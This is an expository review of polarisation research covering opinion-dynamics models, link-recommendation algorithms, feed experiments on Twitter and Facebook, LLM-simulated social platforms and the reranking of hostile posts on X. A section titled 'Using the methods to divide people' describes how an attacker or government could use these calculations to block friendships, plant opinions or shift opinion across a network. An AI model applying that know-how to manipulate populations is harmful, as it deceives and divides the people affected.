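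In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) tested four other models on opinions reported in the European Social Survey. They tuned each model on early waves of the survey, then used it to predict the next wave from the one before. They compared these predictions with the assumption that nothing would change. All four models worked on simulated data but failed on the real surveys. During tuning, most of them "froze", meaning that the best settings the software could find were ones in which people stopped influencing each other.

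The Friedkin–Johnsen model was not among the four, and this test would suit it badly because, once opinions have settled, it too predicts no change between surveys unless the links or the inner opinions change. A platform could test it more directly by reweighting the links within randomly chosen circles of friends, leaving other circles alone, and surveying both groups before and after.

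## Choosing links and exposure to lower disagreement

The Friedkin–Johnsen model lets researchers state the vague aim of reducing polarisation and disagreement as an exact problem, whether or not it describes real platforms well. The problem is to find the change that most lowers the polarisation–disagreement index, P + D. *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (Li and Zhao, 2021) divides the proposed methods into those that alter the network and those that alter people's inner opinions. More recently, researchers have also tried altering how often people post and read. The results come from proofs and computer simulations, not from experiments on users.

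### Redrawing the whole network

Musco and colleagues asked which network would have the lowest index if a planner could distribute a fixed total of link weight in any way. There are endless possible networks, but a computer can approach the best one because the problem is *convex*, which means that averaging the link weights of two networks never gives an index higher than the average of their two indexes. A search therefore can't get stuck at a network that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. The computer can start from any network and keep shifting weight in whichever direction lowers the index.

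This works because polarisation and disagreement count equally. Musco and colleagues prove that the problem is no longer convex when only disagreement counts, and report that other unequal weightings also make it non-convex. Equal weighting is therefore mathematically convenient, but that does not mean the two do equal harm.

In tests with invented opinions for 100 people, the best network linked every pair, but a version with about 700 links instead of 4,950 did almost as well. Linking people at random gave an index only 11 to 35% above the best. Networks in which a few people had most of the links did much worse, with an index up to five and a half times the best.

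Musco and colleagues also redrew the Twitter and Reddit networks that Chitra and Musco later used. On Twitter the index fell from 199.84 to 30.11. On Reddit they report a fall from 138.02 to 0.0022, about 60,000-fold, but the model does not allow such a large fall. In *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, Wang and Kleinberg (2023) proved that, compared with having no links at all, a network can shrink the index by a factor of at most 1 plus the largest combined link weight of any two linked people. The Reddit network had a total weight of 8,969. If all of it went into one link, the two people it joined would have a combined weight of 17,938, since the link counts once for each. The largest possible fall is therefore 17,939-fold, and sharing the weight equally among all pairs would lower the index only about 33-fold.

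A platform could hardly carry out such a plan. Li and Zhao point out that it would have to precisely adjust the interaction between any two people. It would also replace most of the connections users had chosen.

### Adding a few links

In 2021 Zhu, Bao and Zhang proposed keeping the existing network and adding only a small number of links, k. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, describe how the method works:

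1. Calculate everyone's expressed opinion.
2. For each pair on a list of possible links, calculate how much a link between them would lower the index.
3. Add the link that would lower it most.
4. Recalculate and repeat until there are k new links.

Computer scientists call such a method *greedy* because it takes the best option at each step without checking whether another combination would do better. Even so, its result is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best possible, as Starnini and colleagues report.

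For a new link of weight 1 between two people with expressed opinions z₁ and z₂, the formula in step 2 is

fall in P + D = (z₁ − z₂)² ÷ (1 + r)

The number r comes from (I + L)⁻¹, the table that turns inner opinions into expressed ones. Each entry is the share that one person's inner opinion has in a person's expressed opinion. For two people, r is the sum of the shares that their inner opinions have in their own expressed opinions, minus twice the share that each has in the other's. Neither r nor a square can be negative, so the fall can't be negative. Adding a link between any two people therefore never raises the index, a result that Wang and Kleinberg call surprising.

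Suppose Anna and Ben both have an inner opinion of 0, and Carla has an inner opinion of 1. Before there are any links, everyone voices their inner opinion, so r = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for every pair. The formula gives a reduction in the index of 0 ÷ 3 = 0 for linking Anna and Ben. For linking Anna and Carla, it gives a reduction of 1 ÷ 3, from 2/3 to 1/3, which matches the earlier calculation. The algorithm therefore links Anna and Carla.

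Anna now voices 1/3, Carla 2/3 and Ben still 0. Anna's and Carla's inner opinions each have a share of 2/3 in what they voice, and Ben's has a share of 1, so r is 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 for a link from Ben to either of them. A link to Anna would lower the index by 1/24 and a link to Carla by 1/6, so the algorithm adds the link to Carla. Anna and Ben then both voice 1/4 and Carla 1/2. A third link, between Anna and Ben, would change nothing because they already voice the same opinion.

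The guarantee covers only links that add to what people already read. On a real feed, a new friend's posts replace someone else's. If a platform replaced Anna's link to Carla with one to Ben, the index would double from 1/3 to 2/3. Chitra and Musco's simulated platform kept each person's total link weight fixed, so it could increase polarisation without contradicting Wang and Kleinberg's theorem.

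The guarantee also doesn't cover polarisation on its own. Rácz and Rigobon (2022), in *Towards Consensus*, object that disagreement dominates the index in dense networks, because it grows with the number of links while polarisation grows with the number of people. They show that a new link can make polarisation worse. Suppose Ben's inner opinion is 0.4 and only Anna and Carla are linked. Anna voices 1/3, Carla 2/3 and Ben 0.4. If Ben befriends Anna, his voiced opinion falls to 0.375, further from the average of 0.47, and Carla's also moves slightly further from it. Polarisation rises from 0.062 to 0.065, even though the index falls.

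Rácz and Rigobon therefore looked for small sets of links that lower polarisation itself. One of their methods repeatedly links the two people whose expressed opinions differ most, and another picks the link that lowers polarisation fastest per unit of weight. A few links substantially reduced polarisation in several of the six real and artificial networks they tested, especially those that began with separate communities. However, two of their methods made people with extreme opinions more central, probably because they often belong to the pairs that disagree most.

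### What a lower index costs

The index falls partly because people voice opinions further from their inner ones. Researchers call the sum of the squares of these gaps *internal conflict*, C, although it involves no hostility between people. As the previous section explained, P + 2D + C always equals the spread of inner opinions. Chitra and Musco call this a conservation law and credit it to Chen, Lijffijt and De Bie's 2018 paper, *Quantifying and minimizing risk of conflict in social networks*.

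The law follows directly from the equilibrium. With opinions measured from their average, s = z + Lz. Multiplying each side by itself gives s′s = z′z + 2z′Lz + (Lz)′(Lz). The first two terms are P and 2D. The last is C, since Lz is the gap between s and z. The greedy algorithm's two steps show how the parts change:

| | No links | Anna–Carla | Anna–Carla and Ben–Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation (P) | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/24 |
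| Disagreement (D) | 0 | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Index (P + D) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Internal conflict (C) | 0 | 2/9 | 3/8 |
| P + 2D + C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

By the end, polarisation has almost gone, but most of the original spread of opinions has become a gap between what people think and what they voice. Carla fully supports the tax but voices a neutral opinion.

Economists and computer scientists sometimes describe the model's averaging as people's attempt to avoid the discomfort of departing from their own opinion and of differing from their friends. Wang and Kleinberg measure total unhappiness as C + D. The index plus unhappiness is then P + 2D + C, which cannot change while inner opinions stay the same. Any rearrangement of links that lowers the index therefore raises unhappiness by the same amount, which Wang and Kleinberg present as a paradox. In the table, unhappiness rises from 0 to 1/3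 to 1/2.

This is a problem for anyone who treats the index as a measure of social harm, but C + D is a poor measure of happiness. It is zero when nobody has any friends, so it leaves out every reason people want friends. It also assumes that voicing a milder opinion is always uncomfortable, but Anna may not mind at all if Carla has persuaded her that the tax has some merit.

Another approach is to correct people's impressions of what others think. In *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks*, Gehlot, Gan and colleagues (2025) compare the average opinion in each person's circle, including their own, with the average across the whole network. They square these differences and add them up to get the perception gap. If Anna, Ben and Carla all know each other, each one's circle averages 1/3, the same as the whole network, so the gap is zero. Closing the gap doesn't require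 anyone to change what they say.

But it makes choosing links harder. Gehlot and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). Simple greedy methods still came close to the best possible result on real networks.

### Links that people would accept

Users may refuse the friends a platform recommends, so Wang and Kleinberg tested whether the links people are likely to accept also lower the index. They hid 100 real links at a time in the Reddit and Twitter networks and mixed them with between 100 and 1,000 unlinked pairs. Twelve recommendation methods then divided a fixed amount of weight among the pairs. Only the weight on real links took effect, to represent accepted recommendations.

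One neural network achieved up to 95% of the largest possible fall in the index on Reddit when real and false links were equally common. A simpler method based on shared friends mostly achieved less than 20%. Some, but not all, of the more accurate methods lowered the index more. A thirteenth method, which aimed only to lower the index, found the fewest real links but still usually lowered the index most, because the few it found were very effective.

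People tend to accept recommended links to those already close to them in the network. In the formula, this closeness makes r smaller, so these links can lower the index further for a given difference in opinion. For a single issue, the most useful link joins two people who are close in the network but voice very different opinions. When opinions vary from issue to issue, the best links join people in different communities who already have good indirect connections.

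Wang and Kleinberg conclude that links recommended for engagement may not provoke as much conflict as previously thought. This is reasonable for recommendations that add contacts. But every accepted link lowers the index in the model, so a method can score well just by guessing correctly who knows whom. The test could not detect harm from recommendations that draw users' attention away from existing friends.

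Platforms could also change how often users see posts from people they already follow, which would not require new friendships. Rácz and Rigobon suggest using the feed this way, and Starnini and colleagues describe work that adjusts the weights of existing links.

### Faster algorithms

Until recently, even a greedy search was slow on large networks, because calculating (I + L)⁻¹ directly takes about a thousand times longer when the number of users grows tenfold. Sun and colleagues avoid this calculation by using random walks. At each person, a walk stops with probability 1/(1 + d), where d is that person's number of friends, and otherwise moves to one of those friends at random. On average, the inner opinion of the person where a walk stops equals the expressed opinion of the person where it started.

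When the only link is between Anna and Carla, a walk from Anna stops immediately half the time and otherwise moves to Carla. It ends at Anna with probability 2/3 and at Carla with probability 1/3. Anna voices the average inner opinion found where these walks end, which is 1/3. Sun and colleagues start walks only from people who might receive a new link, and end each walk early if it meets the path of an earlier one.

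They used this method to choose 50 links from 10,000 candidates. On Pokec, a social network with 1.6 million users in their data, it took 494 seconds and lowered the index by almost the same amount as an earlier fast version of the greedy algorithm, which took 18,656 seconds. On a Twitter network of 41.7 million users, it took about 42 minutes. *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model* (2025) covers the related task of measuring polarisation, disagreement and internal conflict.

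Adding 50 links has little effect on a network of a million people, however quickly an algorithm chooses them. By the formula, each link lowers the index by less than 1 if opinions run from 0 to 1, so 50 links lower it by less than 50. If inner opinions were spread evenly over the scale, as in Sun and colleagues' other tests, the index for a network of Pokec's size and density would be at least about 4,800. Fifty links could then reduce it by about 1% at most. A platform would have to add many thousands of links to make a noticeable change.

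### Changing people's inner opinions

Other researchers keep the network fixed and look for the people whose inner opinions a planner should change. In 2017 Matakos and co-authors asked which k people would reduce polarisation most if their inner opinions became neutral. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Musco and colleagues studied an easier version, in which the planner can only lower opinions and has a limited total amount of change to divide among everyone. Their algorithm finds the best division efficiently. It mostly targets people with high inner opinions, but position in the network matters too. In one simulation where the total was small, it lowered other people's opinions but not the highest one.

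They present this as a way to understand targeted adverts or recommendations meant to influence what people believe. It avoids Wang and Kleinberg's paradox because changing inner opinions reduces the total that the conservation law holds fixed. But the model doesn't explain the difficult part, which is how an advert would change an inner opinion. It defines an inner opinion as the one thing that social influence does not change.

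### Changing who posts and who reads

Theologis, Gionis and colleagues (2026), in *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media*, consider it unrealistic for a platform to dictate whom people follow or what they believe. They instead modify the Friedkin–Johnsen model to reflect that most people on social media read much more than they post. In their Poster-Observer model, each user has separate probabilities of posting and of reading their feed in a given round. If a user doesn't read, or a friend doesn't post, the weight the user would have given the friend's opinion goes to the user's own last expressed opinion.

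Opinions in this model keep fluctuating around a long-run average, and the fluctuations add to both polarisation and disagreement. In an example with two camps of 50 people, polarisation was highest and disagreement close to zero when one camp neither posted nor read. When that camp posted and read constantly, the two camps moved closer together, but disagreement between friends reached its highest level.

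The researchers then define a problem called CLEAR, which is to adjust the probabilities of posting and reading, within a limited budget, to minimise the expected sum of polarisation and disagreement. Their algorithm first calculates how opinions will fluctuate under the current probabilities. It works backwards through that calculation to find how a small change to each probability would affect the sum, then changes all the probabilities in the direction that lowers it fastest. If the changes exceed the budget or push a probability outside the range from 0 to 1, the algorithm scales them back. It repeats these steps until the improvement is negligible.

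The simulations used six real networks with up to 1.3 million users, but the users' opinions and habits were invented. The most central 1% of users posted in 90% of rounds and read in 10%, while the least central 90% did the opposite. Changing how often people posted was much more effective than changing how often they read, and the algorithm used 61 to 72% of its budget to change posting. It generally made people with extreme opinions post less and read more, and made moderates post more. It also made the most central users read much more often.

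A simpler rule silenced influential extremists and made influential moderates post constantly but stop reading. It worked when opinions were spread evenly, but backfired when the network consisted of two opposed camps with nobody in the middle. The least extreme members of each camp then became its broadcasters and stopped hearing the other side. Disagreement fell, but polarisation rose by more. A platform that promotes moderates would therefore need to check that some of its users actually hold views near the middle.

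Posting is more realistic to control than friendships, because a feed algorithm can show an account's posts to fewer people. Reading is harder to control, because the best plan requires extreme users to read more and a platform cannot make anyone open the app or pay attention. The plan also selects people by their opinions, not their hostility, so a polite person with an unusual view would lose reach.

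### When the platform doesn't know what people think

The greedy algorithm, the changes to inner opinions and the CLEAR plan all require an estimate of each user's opinion. As described in the previous section, small errors in scoring posts can produce large errors in the estimates of inner opinions. People also have opinions on many subjects, and a link meant to bring two people's views on taxation closer may connect people who already agree about immigration.

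One solution is to plan for every possible set of opinions. Chen, Lijffijt and De Bie compared networks by their average risk and by their risk under the worst possible opinions. Changing a few links quickly lowered both. But changes chosen to lower the average risk often left the worst case as bad as before. Changes chosen to lower the worst case generally reduced both, though the calculation was harder.

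Rácz and Rigobon show that limiting worst-case polarisation means removing the network's main bottleneck, where few links join two parts of the network. Polarisation can be highest when opinions divide along this bottleneck. Their method gives each person a number according to which side they are on, then links people whose numbers differ most. It needs no data on opinions, and a new link can never increase the worst-case polarisation, though it may increase the actual polarisation on a particular issue.

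Both approaches assume that contact always draws people together. Rácz and Rigobon acknowledge that, in reality, encountering very different opinions may have no effect or may strengthen a person's existing view.

### Using the methods to divide people

A method for lowering the index can also be used to raise it. Adding a link never raises the index, so removing one never lowers it. A government that wanted a divided opposition could use the same calculation to find the friendships whose loss would raise the index most, then block or restrict those contacts.

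Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, studied an attacker with limited resources who plants inner opinions to create as much disagreement as possible. Planting opposite opinions in two friends makes them disagree, but their friendship then pulls the opinions they express back together. Planting opposite opinions in two separate communities avoids this, but few friends will then disagree with each other. The best attack depends on the structure of the whole network. The researchers also show how to compute a defence efficiently, which in their model means making some people's opinions harder to change.

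Chen and Rácz's *Network disruption* (2020) models an attacker who can take over only a limited number of accounts. The attacker sets their inner opinions to cause as much disagreement or polarisation as possible, and lets the rest of the network behave normally to avoid suspicion.

An attacker may also want to shift opinion in one direction instead of provoking conflict. Besides their method for choosing links, Sun and colleagues provide one for choosing 50 people whose inner opinions, if set to 0, would most lower the average voiced opinion. On a LiveJournal network of 7.5 million users, this took about eight seconds. The calculation is the same whether 0 stands for rejecting a conspiracy theory or supporting the government.

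## What happens when people are shown the other side

The methods for choosing links assume that people move towards the opinions they meet. The links would have no effect if people ignored opposing views, and would increase polarisation if people reacted against them. Researchers have tested the assumption by adding the other side's posts to people's feeds or removing some of their own side's. One experiment found a backlash, another a slight improvement and a third no change.

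### Attraction, indifference and repulsion

Suppose a platform links Anna, whose opinion is −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, with Carla, whose opinion is 0.5. How their opinions then change depends on the rule of influence.

Under *attraction*, people always move towards each other's opinions. If two people each move a tenth of the way, the gap between their opinions shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8 in one round and to 0.64 in the next. The Friedkin–Johnsen model works this way too, except that people's inner opinions stop them from agreeing completely.

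Under *bounded confidence*, people ignore any opinion too far from their own. If the limit is 0.3, Anna and Carla have no effect on each other.

Under *repulsion*, people move away from views that are too far from their own, or from the views of people they dislike. If Anna and Carla each move away by 4% of the gap between them, the gap grows from 1 to 1.08 in one round and to 1.17 in the next.

| Rule | Opinions after one round | Opinion polarisation (0.50 before) |
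|---|---|---|
| Attraction | −0.40 and 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Bounded confidence | −0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repulsion | −0.54 and 0.54 | 0.58 |

The same link can therefore help, do nothing or harm, depending on how people respond to it. The greedy algorithm favours links between people who voice very different opinions. These people are the least likely to listen to each other under bounded confidence, and the most likely to move further apart in their opinions under repulsion.

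Links through moderates are safer. Suppose Anna is at −0.25, Carla at 0.25 and Ben at 0, and the limit is still 0.3. Anna and Carla ignore each other, but both listen to Ben. If each moves a tenth of the way towards him in every round, they are close enough to influence each other directly after five rounds.

*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) combines the three rules. Simulated people move towards opinions less than 0.3 from their own, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from any that are further. Each person sees posts from ten others at a time. The platform either chooses those ten without regard to opinion, favours people with similar views, or stirs up controversy by favouring people whose opinions are about 0.8 away.

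When nobody recoils from opposing views, the neutral platform brings scattered groups together, while the one that favours similarity keeps them apart. When people do recoil, the neutral platform pushes them further from the centre than the similarity platform does. By the end of the simulation, people on the neutral platform were at the extremes of the scale, an average of 1.00 from the centre, compared with 0.95 on the controversial platform and 0.79 on the one that favoured similarity.

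In this model, two camps that repel each other move apart at a speed proportional to how much they see of each other. With the camps at −0.5 and 0.5, Araújo's formula implies that the other camp supplies half of a neutral feed but less than 2% of a feed that favours similarity, so a filter bubble slows their separation.

Researchers disagree about whether people recoil from opposing views. Araújo notes that some studies tracking social networks over time support repulsion, while laboratory experiments, such as the one with 89 Dutch students, find little evidence for it. Repulsion may depend more on who is speaking than on how far apart the opinions are. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models people who trust their own side's choices and distrust the other side's. In the model, if the distrust is stronger than the trust, the two parties can't reach a consensus, and seeing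 more of each other divides them further.

The evidence for bounded confidence is indirect. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, found that people on Reddit and Twitter replied to or followed others within a narrower range of opinion than chance would produce, and that the pattern was strongest for follows. But this shows only whom people choose to interact with. They might still be open to a distant view if a platform showed them one.

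### A month of the other side's tweets

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, recruited 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In autumn 2017 they offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. Every day it retweeted 24 messages from the other side's politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

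Participants gave their views on ten policy statements, on a seven-point scale, before and after the experiment. Republicans invited to follow the liberal account shifted 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) in the conservative direction, relative to Republicans who weren't invited. Democrats invited to follow the conservative account became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

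The researchers describe the Republican shift as substantial and report a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for people who answered every question about the tweets correctly. Estimates of this kind attribute the whole effect of the invitation to the people who complied, so they grow as the definition of compliance gets stricter. Only 53 of the 316 invited Republicans, about one in six, answered everything correctly, and multiplying the invitation's effect of 0.12 points by six gives 0.72, close to the larger figure. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that closer reading produced a stronger backlash.

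The experiment also can't show that Republicans were reacting against liberal views. No group followed an account from its own side, so the cause might have been a month of extra political messages, whatever their slant. Bail and colleagues also suggest that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more women and members of ethnic minorities, or to hearing from elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters.

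### Subscribing to the other side's news

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tried a gentler approach on Facebook. In February and March 2018, 37,494 Americans completed a survey. At the end of the survey, Levy invited a random third of them to subscribe to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times, and another third to subscribe to conservative ones, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. The rest received no invitation. Levy didn't pay anyone to subscribe, but about half of those invited chose at least one outlet.

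Two months later, 17,635 people completed a second survey. Affective polarisation was 0.03 SD lower among people invited to subscribe to opposing outlets than among those invited to subscribe to like-minded ones. For people who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.06 SD, or 0.96 degrees on the feeling thermometer, about as much as affective polarisation rises in the United States in an average year and a half. Their political opinions did not detectably change.

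This comparison is between two kinds of outlet, so the difference could have arisen because like-minded news made people more hostile, rather than because opposing news made them less hostile. A comparison with people who received no invitation suggests that opposing news reduced hostility. Levy advises caution about this result, because the uninvited group was more likely to complete the second survey.

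*The Facebook filter bubble* (American Economic Association, 2021) reports Levy's explanation that people came to understand the other side's arguments better. That would fit a change in feeling without a change in opinion, but it remains a hypothesis.

The change to people's feeds was small. In the first two weeks, people invited to subscribe to opposing outlets saw about 31 extra posts from them, in feeds that typically showed more than 2,300 posts. Those invited to subscribe to like-minded outlets saw 64 extra posts, partly because they subscribed to more outlets. But Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from an opposing outlet they subscribed to than from a like-minded one, which is better evidence of a filter bubble than the Twitter audit found.

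Levy calculates that a feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the thermometer gap by about 3.9 degrees. This estimate assumes the effect keeps growing in proportion to the number of posts, which a short experiment with a few dozen extra posts can't establish.

### Cutting like-minded posts by a third

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger change, as part of the 2020 election project with Meta. For three months, Facebook down-ranked everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's political leaning. Such posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. Among 23,377 users, there was no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's views were.

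The researchers can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight measures. Levy's effect was smaller than that, but they also report that their sample was large enough to detect a change of 0.019 SD in affective polarisation, so they would probably have detected an effect of Levy's size. The two results more likely differ because of what people saw.

Participants saw far fewer posts from their own side, but posts from sources that leaned neither way replaced most of them. The other side's share rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, which works out at about 16 extra posts a day, based on the daily totals. These extra posts came from people and pages with opposing politics but weren't necessarily about politics. If they were as political as participants' feeds in general, only about two of the 16 would have been about politics.

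Participants also partly offset the change by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained and less likely to react to any given post from the other side.

Nyhan and colleagues add that opinions are hard to shift during a presidential campaign, and that adding like-minded posts might increase polarisation more than removing them reduces it. For ethical reasons, they chose not to test the effect of adding posts. Extreme isolation was also fairly uncommon to begin with, as only about one in five American Facebook users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

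### How wide contact can sort people into two camps

Petter Törnberg, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that wide contact can divide a society even if every conversation brings two people closer. In the model used in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), people meet both neighbours and distant strangers, prefer to deal with those who already resemble them, and copy traits from each other. *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* (2025) explains that more long-distance contact speeds up polarisation once the preference for similar people is strong enough.

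The University of Amsterdam's press release *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who has more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. Suppose the two states have equal populations, each split evenly between the parties. Everyone in Mississippi likes baseball and opposes a new tax, while everyone in Texas likes football and supports the tax. Republicans from both states then meet online and copy each other until they all like baseball and oppose the tax. Democrats do the same until they all like football and support the tax.

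If half the population opposed a tax before and half still does, opinion polarisation has not changed. But suppose a Republican and a Democrat in the same town used to disagree only about which party to vote for, and now disagree about everything. Törnberg calls this change *sorting*. In *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, an interview with Hendrix (2022), he explains that sorting matters because it removes occasions when people who vote differently are on the same side. Supporting the same football team, for example, helps such people understand each other.

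This account explains how platforms could increase affective polarisation without filter bubbles. It could also explain why feed experiments find such small effects, since changing one person's feed for three months does not reverse sorting across a whole country. But the model shows only that the process is possible.

Comparisons between countries don't clearly support it either. Affective polarisation fell in Germany, where people also gained long-distance contact online. Törnberg names Switzerland as a country that contains conflict well, but Boxell and colleagues estimate that its thermometer gap widened almost as fast as the American one. Their estimate for Switzerland is very uncertain.

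If Törnberg is right, the damage comes mainly from political allies in different places becoming more alike, not from contact with opponents. A link to an opponent in the same town should do more good than a link to one across the country, because two people in the same town still share local concerns. None of the methods for choosing links takes this into account.

### Simulated users

The models so far reduce people to a few numbers or traits. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) instead simulated a small platform with 500 users whose posts and choices came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each user's age, income, religion, party and interests were based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies. At each step, a random user could write about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Each user's timeline held five posts from accounts they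 followed and five widely reposted ones from strangers.

After 10,000 steps, only about 8% of follows among the parties' supporters crossed party lines. The top tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers. Users who were more partisan tended to have more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

The researchers then tried six changes, in stronger forms than a real platform would probably accept. Showing users more posts from the other party did almost nothing, because they kept engaging with their own side. Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning worked better, raising the cross-party share of follows to about 13%, though it also concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing strangers' posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly, cutting the most-followed user's audience from 203 to 56, but it strengthened the link between partisanship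 and popularity.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their evidence supports this for the party divide, which persisted when posts appeared in chronological order. The evidence is weaker for unequal attention, because half the posts in the original timeline were chosen for their popularity, and inequality fell sharply when the researchers stopped choosing posts that way. The simulation measured who followed and reposted whom, but not how users felt about the other party, so it can't show whether seeing opponents' posts would have made anyone less hostile.

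Such simulations are useful because they can test changes that no company would allow, and they can change everyone's feed at once, which field experiments can't. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns in the basic version with two other language models, so the results are not specific to one model.

Some evidence also suggests that simulated users can respond as people do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested ways of getting people to engage with verified news on 13,835 simulated users. Adding news to feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of people, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. But the researchers compared only this treatment with human data. They did not do so for their main finding, that moving news higher in the feed works best. Clicking on news is also much easier to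 imitate than a gradual change in how someone feels about a rival party.

The main reason for doubt is that a language model learns from what people have written, including a lot about echo chambers and angry partisans. Its simulated partisans may therefore behave the way people expect partisans to. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the models are black boxes with built-in biases, and that their simulation is even harder to match to real data than older kinds of simulation.

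Language models may also overpredict effects. In an example from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a scientist and two language models proposed hypotheses about changing the political mix of people's feeds for six months. The scientist predicted no effect on affective polarisation, while both models predicted one. Proposing a hypothesis is different from simulating a user, but the same bias could affect both. A fairer test would be to have models simulate a field experiment before its results are public, then compare the simulated results with the real ones.

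### Which posts, and from whom

The three field experiments differed in much more than their results.

| | Bail and colleagues | Levy | Nyhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Twitter | Facebook | Facebook |
| People in the final analysis | 1,239 | 17,635 | 23,377 |
| Length | One month | Two months | Three months |
| Change | 24 retweets a day from the other side's elites | Invitation to subscribe to opposing news outlets | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources |
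| Effect on opinions | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative | None detected | None detected |
| Effect on affective polarisation | Not reported | 0.03 SD lower | None detected |

*Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) suggests that Bail and Levy reached different results partly because they measured different kinds of polarisation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Levy also measured opinions and found no backlash.

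The source of the posts is a more promising explanation. Politicians and activists write to rally their own side, often by attacking the other, whereas a newspaper with a political slant still mostly reports events and explains arguments. In a later experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding posts from a balanced set of verified news outlets to people's feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 SD. However, those outlets came from both sides, so the benefit may have come from better information rather than from opposing views.

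People may also take opposing views better in small amounts and from sources they have chosen. Bail's participants received about 720 retweets in a month from an account they had agreed to follow without knowing its politics. Levy's participants chose their outlets and saw a few dozen extra posts. But neither experiment varied the number of posts and the choice of source separately.

In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers showed people real Facebook comments that supported or opposed a post. The opposing comments made Democrats angrier and less curious than Republicans, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from Bail's experiment that Republicans are especially prone to backlash. Both kinds of comments made people spend up to 43% longer looking at the posts.

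The evidence so far favours news and explanation over messages from politicians and activists, but only weakly. A better experiment would attribute the same opposing argument to a politician, a newspaper or an ordinary user, in civil and hostile versions, and measure opinions and feelings some weeks later. The results would also help with choosing links, because current methods describe people only by their opinions and so treat a patient explanation and an insult from the same person as identical.

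## Ranking hostile posts and extreme accounts lower

A platform can make a feed less hostile by ranking posts lower based on their content or their author's behaviour. In 2024 researchers tried using content alone on X and a mixture of the two on Bluesky, a smaller network with a similar design. Unlike most methods for choosing links, neither approach requires an estimate of each user's beliefs.

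### Scoring posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, reports an experiment on posts that express antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA). The study's first draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), explains the method in detail.

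The researchers worked without X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension, which intercepted the posts that X was about to show in the "For You" feed and sent them to the researchers' server. There a language model picked out the political posts, using a broad definition that included social issues and current events. It then counted how many of these eight things each post expressed:

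- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for undemocratic candidates
- support for partisan violence
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- social distance, such as not wanting an opponent as a friend
- biased judgements of politicised facts

The list comes from the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, which measured its eight items as outcomes in people. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as AAPA, and the extension moved it far down the feed. This added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. Participants whose feeds stayed the same had the same delay, so the delay cannot explain the results.

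Suppose a post calls the other party's voters traitors (animosity), tells readers never to befriend one (social distance), demands that its own side refuse every compromise (opposition to cooperation) and dismisses official crime figures as enemy lies (biased judgement of facts). It scores four, so it moves down. A post that only calls the other party's leaders liars might score one or two and would stay where it was.

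The score measures how many kinds of hostility a post contains, not how serious they are. A short post urging readers to attack a polling station might express only two kinds, support for violence and support for undemocratic practices, so it would score two and not be ranked lower.

Jia, Lam and co-authors developed the classifier for an earlier laboratory study, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2024). According to Piccardi and colleagues, it agreed with trained human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, and using it to alter a fixed feed reduced polarisation. But a fixed feed contains the same posts for everyone, so the study could not show what would happen in people's own feeds.

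Before the researchers changed those feeds, 32% of the posts that participants viewed were political, and a third of these were AAPA. AAPA posts therefore made up 10.6% of everything participants saw, or about 17 of the 158 posts they viewed on an average day. The typical X user probably sees fewer, because the researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

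### Fewer hostile posts, or more

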